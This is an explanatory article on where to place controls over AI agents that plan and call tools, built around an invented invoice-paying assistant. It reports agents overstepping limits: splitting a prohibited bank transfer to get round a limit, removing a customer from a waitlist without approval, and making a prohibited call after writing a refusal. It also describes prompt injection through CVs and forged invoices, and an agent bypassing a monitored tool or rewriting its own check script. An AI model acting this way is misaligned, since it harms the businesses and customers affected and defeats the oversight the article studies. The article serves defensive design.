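# Where to place control over AI agents that plan and call tools

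## How does an agent that plans and calls tools differ from a system that answers a prompt?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses, step by step, which actions to take towards a goal. A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, and on its own it can only produce text. An agent connects the model to other software, which carries out some of what the model writes, such as running a database query, making a payment or sending an email. Companies use agents as coding assistants, in customer service and for routine office work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that the term has no consensus definition. It instead describes common features of agents, which are some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal that a user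 has set.

Agents raise a control problem that earlier uses of language models mostly did not, because an agent acts while it runs, often without anyone checking its actions first.

### One prompt, one answer

In the earlier arrangement, an application sends the model text, receives text back, and keeps no record of the exchange. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes this as "one prompt in, one answer out". Suppose an accounts clerk pastes in a supplier's invoice and asks whether the total matches the purchase order. The model replies that it does, and the clerk reads the reply and decides whether to pay. The reply may be wrong, and a hurried clerk may pay because of it, but no money moves until the clerk makes the payment.

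The obvious place to control a system that answers a prompt is between the answer and its reader, because whoever checks the answer there sees everything the system did. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber security agencies similarly distinguish generative AI, which produces content for people to use, from agentic AI, which connects to software systems and can plan and act without a person stepping in.

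### The agent loop

The agent loop is the cycle of taking a goal, planning, calling a tool, evaluating the result and replanning. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's goal, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run outside software. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

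The agent retrieves context the same way. It searches a mailbox or a document store, and what it finds is added to the prompt. The model evaluates the latest result by comparing it with the goal. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a loop that exits if the updated state satisfies the goal and otherwise uses the new state to inform the next action. A large goal is split into subgoals, each with its own loop. None of this requires a written plan. Alenezi notes that some systems have a separate planner that produces a graph of tasks, while in others the plan emerges in the model's output as it goes along.

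Alenezi traces the pattern to ReAct, an influential template that interleaves reasoning with actions so that each step can use the result of the last. Control by a loop is older than language models. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) finds the same structure in the sense-plan-act cycle of robotics and the monitor-analyse-plan-execute cycle of self-managing computer systems.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fix some failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and reports that all three now pass. The loop does not return control to the developer's own program between those turns, but the developer can install a hook, a piece of code that changes or blocks a tool call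 before it runs. Hooks are possible because the model only requests an action and ordinary software performs it, so something else can intervene between the two steps.

The changes an agent makes matter more than its closing message. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changes on the user's machine, and those changes have already been made when the closing message appears. This may matter little for code, since a programmer can usually restore the old version, but other effects are harder to undo. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the removal.

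### An invoice assistant

In an invented example, a company sets up an assistant that reads supplier invoices from email, checks them against the company's ledger, pays the suppliers and writes to them. It has four tools: mailbox search, ledger query, payment and email. The company gives it three rules.

1. It may pay no more than $1,000 to one supplier in a day without a person's approval.
2. It may send no customer data outside the company.
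3. It may make no payment after the company has withdrawn its authority to pay.

A clerk asks the assistant to pay a new invoice from Northgate Paper if it is correct. The model plans to find the invoice, compare it with the order, pay it, and tell the supplier. It requests a mailbox search, which returns an invoice for $640, and then a ledger query, which returns an order for $600. Because the amounts differ, the model changes its plan and requests a second mailbox search for an explanation. The search finds a message in which a warehouse manager accepted a $40 charge for fast delivery. Another ledger query shows no other payment to Northgate that day. The model requests a payment of $640, the payment system returns a reference number, and the assistant emails Northgate that the money is on its way. The clerk sees nothing until the assistant then reports, "Northgate invoice paid, $640."

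*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a step as a single model call, tool call or handover to another agent, together with its input and output. A run is one execution of a task from start to finish, recorded as an ordered sequence of steps. The Northgate run has thirteen steps: six tool calls, a model call before each, and a final model call that produces the message to the clerk. The payment is the tenth step.

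A control point is a place in or around the loop where something other than the agent can observe, change or stop what happens. Interception means catching a message or tool call in transit and allowing, blocking or changing it. A gate is a component that decides on a proposed tool call before it executes. If the company puts a gate in front of the payment tool, the model's request for $640 doesn't reach the tool unless the gate allows it.

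The gate needs something to decide by. A policy is a rule that says which actions, or which sequences of actions, are violations. Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function,

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where A is the agent's identity, P the run so far, s\* the proposed next action, and Σ a record of relevant facts that no single run contains. The output is the probability that carrying out s\* would break the rule. For the first of the company's rules, A is the invoice assistant, P the nine steps before the payment, s\* the payment of $640, and Σ would hold whatever other agents had paid Northgate that day. The function returns 0 if the day's total stays within $1,000 or if P contains a person's approval, and 1 if neither holds. Kaptein and colleagues insist that the same inputs must always give the same output, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

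### Five differences

Kaptein and colleagues list five properties that distinguish agents from the systems engineers designed existing controls for. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, so any measurements come from other people. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing a product to evaluate policies for agents.

The same agent can behave differently on the same task. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents repeatedly on identical questions from a research benchmark and found 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested 19 tasks closer to office work, involving things like contacts, calendars and email. Six models performed each task ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input,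 so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments (the details filled in for each call) scored 0.69. The score for arguments fell to 0.52 when requests were deliberately vague.

Yagubyan regards the variation in arguments as benign because it did not predict failure, and much of it was in how a search query or a date was phrased. That is less reassuring for a payment, where the amount and the account number are both arguments. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may score differently, but for any agent whose runs vary, a passed test covers only the course the agent took in that run. Given the Northgate invoice a second time, the assistant might just as reasonably skip the mailbox and write to the supplier to ask about the $40.

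The second property is that the agent picks its tools at run time. A conventional payment program queries the ledger and then pays, in the order its programmer set. The assistant chose its second mailbox search only after it saw the mismatch. If its tools had included a customer database, it might have looked for the explanation there, and customer records would then have been in its prompt when it wrote to Northgate.

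What the agent reads therefore influences what it does, and outsiders write much of what it reads. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. He explains that a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, since it processes both as text to continue, and he thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully eliminate the attack. The recruiter's system could be one that only answers prompts, and a person might notice the odd recommendation before acting on it. But if an assistant with a payment tool reads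 an invoice with a hidden line that gives new bank details and demands immediate payment, it could send the money before anyone notices.

Runs also vary in length. Kaptein and colleagues have seen them range from a handful of steps to thousands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the number of turns is unlimited by default, though a developer can set a limit. Some developers forget, or set a limit that does not cover the part of the program that repeats. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could go on calling models or tools with no effective bound, and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects. That is under one per cent of projects, but the scan could find only loops that are visible in the source code. Such a loop runs up computing fees and can repeat its effects on the outside world. If the payment system is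 slow to respond and the assistant takes the delay for a failure, it may pay Northgate's $640 again, which would break the first rule.

An agent that can write and execute code can alter the software it runs on, though not the model itself, by creating new tools or rewriting its own instructions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a small function to send email directly, bypassing the email tool that the company monitors. They call this an emerging concern because most agents deployed in companies did not have unrestricted code execution when they wrote in March 2026. Such access is closer to normal for coding agents, since both Codex and Claude Code come with a tool for running commands on the user's computer. The invoice assistant as described cannot bypass its tools this way, but it could if the company gave it a scripting tool to parse invoices in odd formats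 and left that tool connected to the network.

Finally, one agent may hand a task to another and carry on once it receives the result, and some agents can create sub-agents for this purpose. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank with an advisory agent and a trading agent on opposite sides of an information barrier, a rule that keeps knowledge of pending deals away from traders. The advisory agent reads deal data and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Both agents stay within their own permissions, but the exchange may breach the barrier, and only someone who can see both runs would know. A similar problem could arise in the accounts department. If it starts a second copy of the assistant to clear a backlog, and each copy pays Northgate $640 on the same day, neither has exceeded $1,000, but the company has paid $1,280.

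Some of these properties are newer than others. Conventional programs also loop an unpredictable number of times, and they have long passed work to one another. But a conventional payment program does not choose its next operation by interpreting a message from a stranger. That seems to be the most fundamental difference, and it makes the others harder to manage because the company cannot list in advance the sequences of operations it would need to check.

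With the prompt-response system, the company could check the answer before it reached the clerk. The Northgate run has no single equivalent point. The company could examine the goal before the run starts, the plan, or the text of the invoice before it reaches the model. It could also hold the payment request for a check, restrict what the payment system will accept from the assistant, or read the record afterwards. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) counts seven such points, from the formation of the plan to the writing of the audit record. They differ in how much of the run the company can see and whether the money has already been sent. Where should the company place a control to enforce its three rules?

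## At which points in the loop can a control act?

Tallam's reference architecture for supervising a company's agents while they run has seven control points: plan formation, context retrieval, tool selection, argument generation, action commit, output return and the audit record. At each stage, a component separate from the model compares what the agent is doing with the company's policies and can intervene. Tallam built and timed that component, but with a simulated agent and simulated enforcement systems, so the claims about what each point is good for are based on argument.

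### The seven points in the Northgate run

At plan formation, the company can see the goal and the whole intended sequence, from finding Northgate's invoice to telling the supplier. Changing the plan is easy because no step has run yet. The company can also judge the combined effect of the steps. In Tallam's example, a user tells an assistant to "clean up my calendar". The assistant may have permission to cancel any one meeting, but a policy could send the user any plan that cancels more than a set number before it runs. However, some facts are still missing at this point, such as the amount of Northgate's invoice. If the invoice and the order do not match, the assistant changes its plan, and the company would have to check the new plan as well.

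During context retrieval, the agent fetches material to read. The company can see the query and the documents it might return, and can remove some of them before any text enters the prompt. A mail connection often opens the whole mailbox, but Tallam would limit the agent to the thread that the task concerns. The invoice assistant might get only messages from Northgate and the warehouse. If customer records never enter the prompt, the assistant cannot leak them in an email. The main drawback is delay. Checking each record against detailed classifications can take seconds, so Tallam recommends working out in advance what each agent may read.

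At tool selection, the assistant has picked the payment tool but has not filled in the payment details. The company can check whether the assistant may use that tool at this stage, which is enough to enforce the rule against paying after the company has withdrawn the assistant's authority. The company can also let the call go ahead with reduced permissions by issuing a temporary credential, which takes tens of milliseconds.

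The model supplies the $640 and Northgate's account number at argument generation. The company can then check the amount against the daily limit and the account number against the one on file. It can refuse the call or correct a detail, though a mistaken correction would produce a bad payment that the model never proposed.

Action commit is the moment when the call leaves for the payment system, and the company's last chance to stop it without having to undo anything. The complete request is visible at this point. Tallam requires the agent software to save a checkpoint here, a copy of the agent's state that takes more storage as the prompt grows. The request should also carry an idempotency token, an identifier that lets the payment system recognise a repeated request. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar technique from older distributed systems, which suppress duplicates by giving each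 request a stable identity and keeping a lasting record of completed ones. If the assistant mistakes a slow reply for a failure and sends the request again, the token would prevent a double payment, provided the second attempt carries the same one.

Output return comes after the tool has run and before its response reaches the model. By the time the payment system returns its reference number, the money has gone, but the company can still hold back the email to Northgate. For a mailbox search, this is the last chance to remove hidden instructions from the results before the model plans with them. Detecting such instructions is unreliable, so Tallam relies more on blocking the actions they would lead to.

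Finally, the company seals the audit record. At this point it can check that the record is complete and protect its ability to reconstruct the run later, but it can't change what happened to the money. Tallam stored records in a chain, each containing a fingerprint of the one before, and deleted one record at random in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone exposed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed deletions of the last record, because no later record contains its fingerprint. Adding a periodic signed statement of the chain's latest entry raised detection to 100%.

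### Early points and available hooks

Tallam considers plan formation the most powerful of the seven points because it comes earliest and gives the broadest view, but current agent software exposes it to outside control least often. Action commit is available everywhere because it coincides with the tool call, and existing systems use it most. *Metis* (2026), which describes software for running coding agents, limits its claim to control exercised after the agent has proposed a call.

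The hooks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fit this pattern. Crosley, in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, counts 30 hook events as of July 2026. The main ones fire once per session, once per turn, or before and after each tool call, and others fire on events such as configuration changes. Crosley names no event that marks the formation of a plan. The hook before a tool call is still a strong control. Returning "deny" blocks the call even when the user has turned off permission checks, and returning "allow" cannot override a prohibition in the settings.

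Anthropic's reference for these hooks includes a short script that denies any command containing "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. The script examines only the text of the command, so it can't determine whether the folder holds temporary files or someone's only copy of their work, or whether the agent has a good reason to delete it. This is what Tallam means by saying that a control at the commit point has the least information about intention. Similarly, a request to pay $640 can look the same whether the assistant matched it to an order or took it from a forged invoice.

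The ranking depends on the rule, though. If a rule covers combinations of actions, such as reading customer data and then emailing an outsider, the plan may show the problem before either action happens. The company can't check the $1,000 limit against the plan, because the plan does not contain an amount. The commit point's disadvantage also shrinks if the gate has a record of the earlier steps, because the gate can then check that the assistant found a matching order.

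Tallam proposes to measure agent software by its "mediation coverage", the fraction of the seven points at which the software lets a company intervene. Software with only a commit hook scores 1/7. The measure gives every point the same weight, although Tallam says they differ in value. Software that allowed intervention everywhere except at commit would score 6/7, yet the company could not hold a payment at the last moment. Tallam advises companies with an existing agent to start at the commit point and work backwards as their software allows, with plan formation last.

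### Does every agent have all seven?

According to Tallam, the seven points are structural and present in any agent design, even if some are less explicit than others. This claim is most plausible for a system with a separate planner, which produces a plan that other software can read. In a single-loop agent, Tallam treats the text the model is about to generate as the plan, but nobody can inspect that text because it does not exist yet.

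Other points overlap in practice. A model usually returns a tool's name and arguments in one reply, so tool selection and argument generation are both finished before the harness can act, and commit follows immediately. The assistant's mailbox search counts as context retrieval, but it is also a tool call, so it passes through selection, arguments, commit and return like any other.

The seven points may be better understood as questions a company can ask about an action, such as what it is for, what the agent will read, which tool it will use, and with what details. These questions make sense for any agent, but the number of separate places to ask them depends on the software. No proof or survey of agent software supports the claim that every agent has seven such places.

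### Six interventions beyond allow and deny

An ordinary permission check has two possible answers, allow and deny. Tallam defines six further interventions.

| Intervention | What happens | Example with the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The run stops where it is until a condition holds or a time limit passes. | The payment waits while software rechecks whether the company has withdrawn its authority to pay. |
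| Escalate | A person or system with more authority decides, and the run waits for the answer. | A payment of $1,200 goes to a manager. |
| Narrow | The run continues with fewer permissions. | Once the assistant has read customer data, it can no longer email anyone outside the company. |
| Modify | Software changes the plan, query, call details or response, and the agent continues with the changed version. | Software replaces the account number in the payment request with the one on file. |
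| Defer | The action goes ahead only if a condition comes to hold before a deadline. Otherwise the software decides again. | The payment waits for the warehouse to confirm delivery by five o'clock, and goes to a manager if it does not. |
| Roll back | The run returns to a checkpoint, and software reverses what the agent has done since. | A payment still in the bank's queue proves to be a duplicate. Software cancels it and returns the assistant to the step before. |

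Pause and defer are similar, but under Tallam's definitions a paused run resumes when time runs out, while a deferred action gets a new decision. If a company paused a payment with a time limit and had no later check, the payment could go ahead because the recheck was slow.

A control can intervene more than once in a single action. In Tallam's example, an agent fetches a quarterly report to summarise it. When the agent selects a tool, the control narrows the agent's permissions so that it cannot write to anyone outside the company for the rest of the session. This restriction is part of a larger scheme for tracking delegated authority. When the agent generates the tool's arguments, the control modifies the request so that personal details arrive as coded substitutes. The control allows the action at its other decision points.

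Tallam also claims that the six are complete, meaning that no decision a company needs to make about an agent falls outside them. The argument is that they cover every kind of intervention seen in deployed systems and in recent research on agent security. Tallam acknowledges that this is not a formal proof, which would need an agreed model of agents' actions and the threats to them.

Some interventions on other lists do not fit the claim neatly. Kaptein and colleagues use three outcomes: pass, steer and block. Steering can mean asking a person, which is the same as escalating, or adding a hint about the rules to the agent's prompt, which counts as modifying only if that term is read broadly. In O'Reilly's *Fast paths and slow paths*, Varun Raj includes tightening the confidence threshold for later decisions. This changes the control's settings rather than the current action, so it is hard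 to place among the six.

Denying an action raises the question of what happens to the rest of the task. Tallam treats denial as a pause that never ends. In Kaptein and colleagues' work, a blocked action makes the task fail. A control could also refuse one call and let the agent carry on. All three stop the denied action, such as a payment, but they differ in what the agent can do next, so a company would want to choose between them.

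The architecture is also inconsistent. Tallam states that any of the six is available at every point, but the paper's table of technical requirements leaves out rollback at context retrieval and deferral at argument generation. At the audit record, the table allows only changes to the record itself and later compensation for the action. The six are a useful vocabulary, much richer than allow and deny, but the case that they are complete is weak.

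### Why a sent email cannot be rolled back

Rollback is the most demanding of the six because an agent's work changes two things that must both be restored. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls them the epistemic state, which is the agent's context and the information it has gathered, and the world state, which is what its actions have changed outside. Restoring a saved copy of the prompt recovers the epistemic state, but the world state is recoverable only if every action that changed it can be reversed by another action. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both to an earlier checkpoint and lets the agent keep information from the failed attempt. This suits an environment that a company can copy and restore, such as the files a coding agent works on, but Northgate cannot do that with its mailbox.

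When an action can't be reversed exactly, a compensating action may offset its effect. The idea comes from databases, where Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described "sagas" in 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga breaks a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with an operation that can undo its side effects. If a run reserves $640, schedules a payment and then fails, the software works backwards, cancelling the payment and then releasing the money.

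Agents make this harder because they choose their steps as they go, so a programmer cannot write out the compensation for a whole run beforehand. SagaLLM, an earlier system, uses a language model to find the compensating operation for each tool and fill in its details. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* argues that the model can get these wrong, which turns the attempted repair into another error. *POLAR* (2026) instead checks a proposed call before it runs. It looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the call, and rejects the call if its reversibility falls below a threshold.

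Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The email telling Northgate that its money is on the way fails the last two. The company that sent it cannot remove it from Northgate's mailbox, and somebody there may already have read it. A second email correcting the first may be good enough if the mistake was a wrong payment date, but it cannot undo a disclosure of customer data.

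A completed payment is a less clear case, because Northgate could return the $640 but the company cannot make it do so with another tool call. In an example about a bank, Tallam classes executed payments as non-compensable and requires a person to approve each one beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a known cost, hard to recover, and irreversible. A payment that only the supplier can return seems to belong in "hard to recover", for which they also suggest asking a person every time. The invoice assistant's $1,000 limit is looser. In effect, the company has decided that it can bear losses of that size to avoid having to approve every small invoice.

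Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 agent tools and classed 333 (62%) as having no effect. Of the 203 that change something, they classed 115 as irreversible. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft. Sufi rated 67 of the other tools as less recoverable than the draft had, and six as more recoverable. The exact share is uncertain, but a company can't safely assume that most of its agent's changes can be undone.

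Even when an agent's action can be undone, the undo can also remove other people's later work, so a company needs to check what else it will remove. In one set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved original. In all eight cases, this removed both edits. Merging the versions saved both the file and the later edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the software left the file alone for someone to sort out. A similar test deleted a database table that an agent had created. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, but a row that someone had since added to the table was lost.

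*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. For payments and messages, at least, a control before the commit point serves the company better than a plan to repair the damage afterwards.

### Observing and enforcing

Tallam uses "mediation" for observing a step and evaluating the policies that apply to it, and "enforcement" only for blocking, changing or reversing something. A company can therefore mediate at a control point without intervening, and most mediated actions go ahead as the agent proposed them.

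Observing is useful even without blocking, because later decisions depend on it. The company would probably never block the assistant's ledger queries, but if it does not record them, the gate at the payment tool cannot verify that the assistant checked the order. Tallam even argues that having a control present at every point is not an extra burden, since each observation informs later decisions.

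In a simulation with 32 policy clauses, Tallam's component took on average about 5 to 15 millionths of a second to make a decision, far less than the tenth of a second to several seconds that an agent's action typically takes. But the simulation left out the slow work of classifying real data. Observation also produces an audit trail, which Kaptein and colleagues point out contains the sensitive data it is supposed to protect, so it needs access controls and limits on how long the company keeps it.

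Observation without enforcement can only detect violations. Kaptein and colleagues regard reviewing logs afterwards as a fallback for when a company cannot intervene, for example because it uses another firm's agent and receives only the logs. But they recommend observing new policies for a period before enforcing them, while the software records what it would have blocked and the company looks for mistakes. Raj wants continuous observation and selective intervention, with most steps going ahead unchecked within limits set in advance. Either way, the company must be able to act on what it sees in time, because a duplicate payment first noticed in the next morning's log has already been made.

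### Inside or outside the agent?

Tallam's decisions are fast partly because the component that makes them runs in the same process (the running program) as the agent or in a separate one next to it. Whether it should be that close to the agent is disputed.

An article on Radar, a site run by the technology publisher O'Reilly, argues that companies have put governance in the wrong place, because policies, pre-launch reviews and later audits all sit outside the running system. It describes a customer-support agent that works from policy documents, some of them outdated. For months the agent's decisions drift away from current policy, though no single action clearly breaks a rule. When an audit finds a problem, the logs record what the agent did but not which documents it relied on. The article concludes that governance can work effectively only inside the AI application, while it makes decisions.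 *Governing AI that actually listens*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, similarly argues that executable rules should travel with the system and take effect "inside the deployed agent itself". In its example, the rules could stop an insulin delivery system from giving a risky dose and alert a clinician.

Kaptein and colleagues seem to take the opposite view. They call checks that run within the agent's own process self-regulation, which they say may be useful but is not governance. One reason is that an agent that can write code could bypass the checks. Even if the agent cannot bypass them, the company cannot audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent.

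Much of this disagreement is about the word "outside". In the O'Reilly article it mostly means before or after the run. For Kaptein and colleagues it means beyond the agent's control, and their preferred component also works during the run. The O'Reilly article separates execution, which includes retrieving documents and calling tools, from the authority to permit or stop those actions. It places that authority in a control layer separate from the application's own logic. This is close to what Kaptein and colleagues want, as long as no action can bypass the layer.

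*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software built on the same separation. The model proposes an action and the application that hosts the agent authorises its execution, so the control is inside the application but outside the model's authority. Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of safety, and how well the separation works depends on its implementation.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the agent can skip or change the check, and even advocates of outside control are not entirely consistent on this. Tallam allows the deciding component to run in the agent's own process, which leaves it open to the objection about self-regulation. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent asks for a decision and could fail to ask, from enforced compliance, where no action can proceed without a decision. Yet they describe their own product as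 an engine that agents call before each step, which is enforcement only if the surrounding software makes the call unavoidable.

Where a rule is stored matters for the same reason. In Anthropic's example, the script that blocks "rm -rf" is in the folder of the project the agent is working on. The harness runs the script, so the model cannot skip it. But if the agent has permission to edit everything in that folder, and no other setting protects the script, it could rewrite the rule.

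The invoice assistant's $1,000 check could be a few lines in the assistant's own program, or a separate service on the same machine that holds the only credentials the payment system accepts. Both would act at run time and inside the company's application. The assistant's program could skip its own check and still make the payment, but it could not pay without going through the service.

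## What can a check on each message or tool call guarantee?

What a check can guarantee depends on the information it has and on the kind of rule. A payment service that the invoice assistant can't bypass can keep each day's payments to Northgate within $1,000 in every run, but it can't ensure that the assistant eventually confirms every payment it makes.

### Filters, allowlists and gates

The simplest form of interception is a filter, which examines text on its way into or out of the model. A prompt filter might look for hidden instructions in an invoice, and an output filter might look for a customer's bank details in a draft email. A tool allowlist limits which tools an agent may use. If the payment tool isn't on the list, the agent can't use it, even if an invoice contains instructions to do so. But an allowlist doesn't restrict the details of a call, so an agent that may use the payment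 tool can pay any amount. A gate can examine those details, allowing a payment of $640 and refusing one of $6,400.

In March 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a gate for general use (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gate sits between an agent and its tools and blocks every call that no policy permits. In one example, a shop's agent may give a bulk discount only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, and never on limited editions or seasonal specials. When the agent requests a list of its tools, the gate leaves out any that the policies would always forbid, which keeps them out of the model's prompt. In June 2026, AWS added filters for prompt injection and sensitive data to the gate (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails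 in policy*, 2026).

Some of the facts these policies check are more reliable than others. The customer's platinum status comes from a login token that the model can't change, but the model writes the details of the tool call. Another of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order, and takes the order date from those details. If the model enters the wrong date, the gate can let a late refund through, though the refund tool could still catch the error by looking up the real date. The gate guarantees that the request satisfies the rule, but not that the information in the request is true.

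Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a similar gate, the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026. It checks each tool call against fixed rules, then allows it, denies it or requires approval. The usual alternative is to put the rules in the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. Microsoft tested that approach with 45 adversarial and 15 valid prompts and measured a violation rate of 26.67%. This was a small internal test by a company promoting its own gate, but it supports Microsoft's conclusion that instructions to a model are not a security boundary. The toolkit does not yet detect a harmful sequence of calls if its rules allow each call individually.

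### The reference monitor

These gates apply an old idea from operating systems, the reference monitor, which is a component that decides whether a program may use a file or other resource. It must check every attempt, programs must be unable to bypass or alter it, and people must be able to analyse and test it.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A remembered result could break the company's third rule, which forbids payments after the company has withdrawn the assistant's authority. If the gate checks that authority only in the morning and the company withdraws it at noon, the gate will keep approving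 payments all afternoon.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that systems refuse access by default and list what they permit, as the AWS gate does. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions usually lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

The principle is harder to apply to an agent's tools than to files. An operating system can determine exactly whether a program has permission to write to a file. But the company's gate has to determine whether an email contains customer data. That depends on what the text means, so the gate can check every email and still get some wrong.

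### What text filters miss

A filter that examines only messages can't stop an action that no message mentions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares what two models wrote about prohibited bank transfers with what they did when they had a tool to make such transfers.

The simulated bank had a limit of $1,000 per transfer and forbade splitting a larger sum to get around it. Each model received every prompt under three conditions. In the first, it could only answer in text. In the second, it had a transfer tool, and the bank recorded prohibited transfers but let them go through. In the third, it had the same tool, but the bank blocked prohibited transfers. There were 50 prompts of each of five kinds: baseline, ambiguous wording, arithmetic, claims of special authority, and emergencies. With two models and three conditions,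 this made 1,500 trials.

Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B gave no prohibited advice. With the transfer tool, it attempted or made prohibited transfers in 63% of baseline scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones. Mistral 7B did so in none of the baseline scenarios but in 76% of the ambiguous ones. According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but in its results Mistral gave prohibited advice in up to 18% of cases, depending on the kind of prompt.

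In one example, the user asks for a transfer of $2,000 as an internal correction. Without tools, the model refuses and cites the limit. When it has the tool and there is no blocking, it says it will make two separate transactions, then transfers $1,000 twice. With blocking, it requests the full $2,000 and the bank stops the transfer.

These percentages are a poor guide to today's agents because Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3.1 (2024) are far behind current models. Yu and colleagues also designed the prompts as stress tests, so they expect lower rates in everyday use. However, pressure does not explain Llama's behaviour, because its rate in emergencies was 12%, well below the baseline.

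The study also did not test any filters. In the $2,000 example, a filter on the agent's messages might have caught the plan to split the transfer, because the agent announced it. But Yu and colleagues saw cases in which an agent wrote a refusal and made the prohibited call anyway, and a filter on messages would have missed those calls. The study therefore gives good reason not to assume that a model that answers safely in conversation will act safely with tools.

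Yu and colleagues also argue that blocking can hide how often an agent tries to break a rule. On the arithmetic prompts, Llama attempted prohibited transfers in 82% of scenarios but completed them in only 41%. These figures cover 100 trials, apparently the 50 with blocking and the 50 without. If Llama attempted a violation in 41 trials in each group, the difference arises only because the bank blocked transfers in half the trials. The general point still holds, because a company that counts only completed violations will miss the attempts that its gate stopped.

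A gate might not have stopped the split transfer either. If it compared each amount with the $1,000 limit and kept no record of earlier transfers, it would have allowed both.

### Access control ignores the past

A gate without a record uses only some of the inputs to the policy function π(A, P, s\*, Σ). Kaptein and colleagues treat ordinary access control, which includes allowlists, as a special case:

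π(A, P, s\*, Σ) = 0 if the type of action s\* is on the list of those allowed to agent A, and 1 otherwise.

The result does not depend on the steps so far (P), the shared record (Σ) or the details of the call. If the assistant may make payments, the function returns 0 for both the first and the fiftieth payment of the day.

The AWS gate also uses the details of the call, so it can enforce a $1,000 limit by refusing a single payment of $1,200. But companies write the gate's policies in Cedar, which stores no state, so a policy can't keep a running total. Two payments of $640 to Northgate would each pass.

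Other software can store the history that a check needs. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a design for checks of this kind, each check is independent, and the program that runs the agent supplies a snapshot of any history the policy needs. The snapshot could include the $640 that the company has already paid Northgate today, so the policy would only have to add the new payment. The $640 figure should come from the payment system's records, because the model could get it wrong.

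For all eight example policies that Kaptein and colleagues give, a gate can check each step using a few stored values instead of rereading the whole run. These values include whether a person has given approval, how many steps the agent has taken, and the most sensitive data it has read. The paper classes three of the policies as dependent only on the agent's identity, so the company could check those once before the run. That classification seems wrong for one of the three, which restricts an agent to certain hours. An assistant that must stop at 5:00 could start a run at 4:55 and still be making payments at 5:10, so the gate needs to check the time at each payment.

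### Combining several rules into one score

When several policies apply to one action, Kaptein and colleagues combine their outputs into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

Suppose a payment has a probability of 0.1 of breaking one rule and 0.2 of breaking another. The probability that it breaks neither is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the combined score is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

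This calculation assumes the two violations are independent, meaning that a payment that breaks one rule is neither more nor less likely to break the other. The paper does not state this assumption. The correct answer is 0.2 if every payment that breaks the first rule also breaks the second, and 0.3 if no payment can break both.

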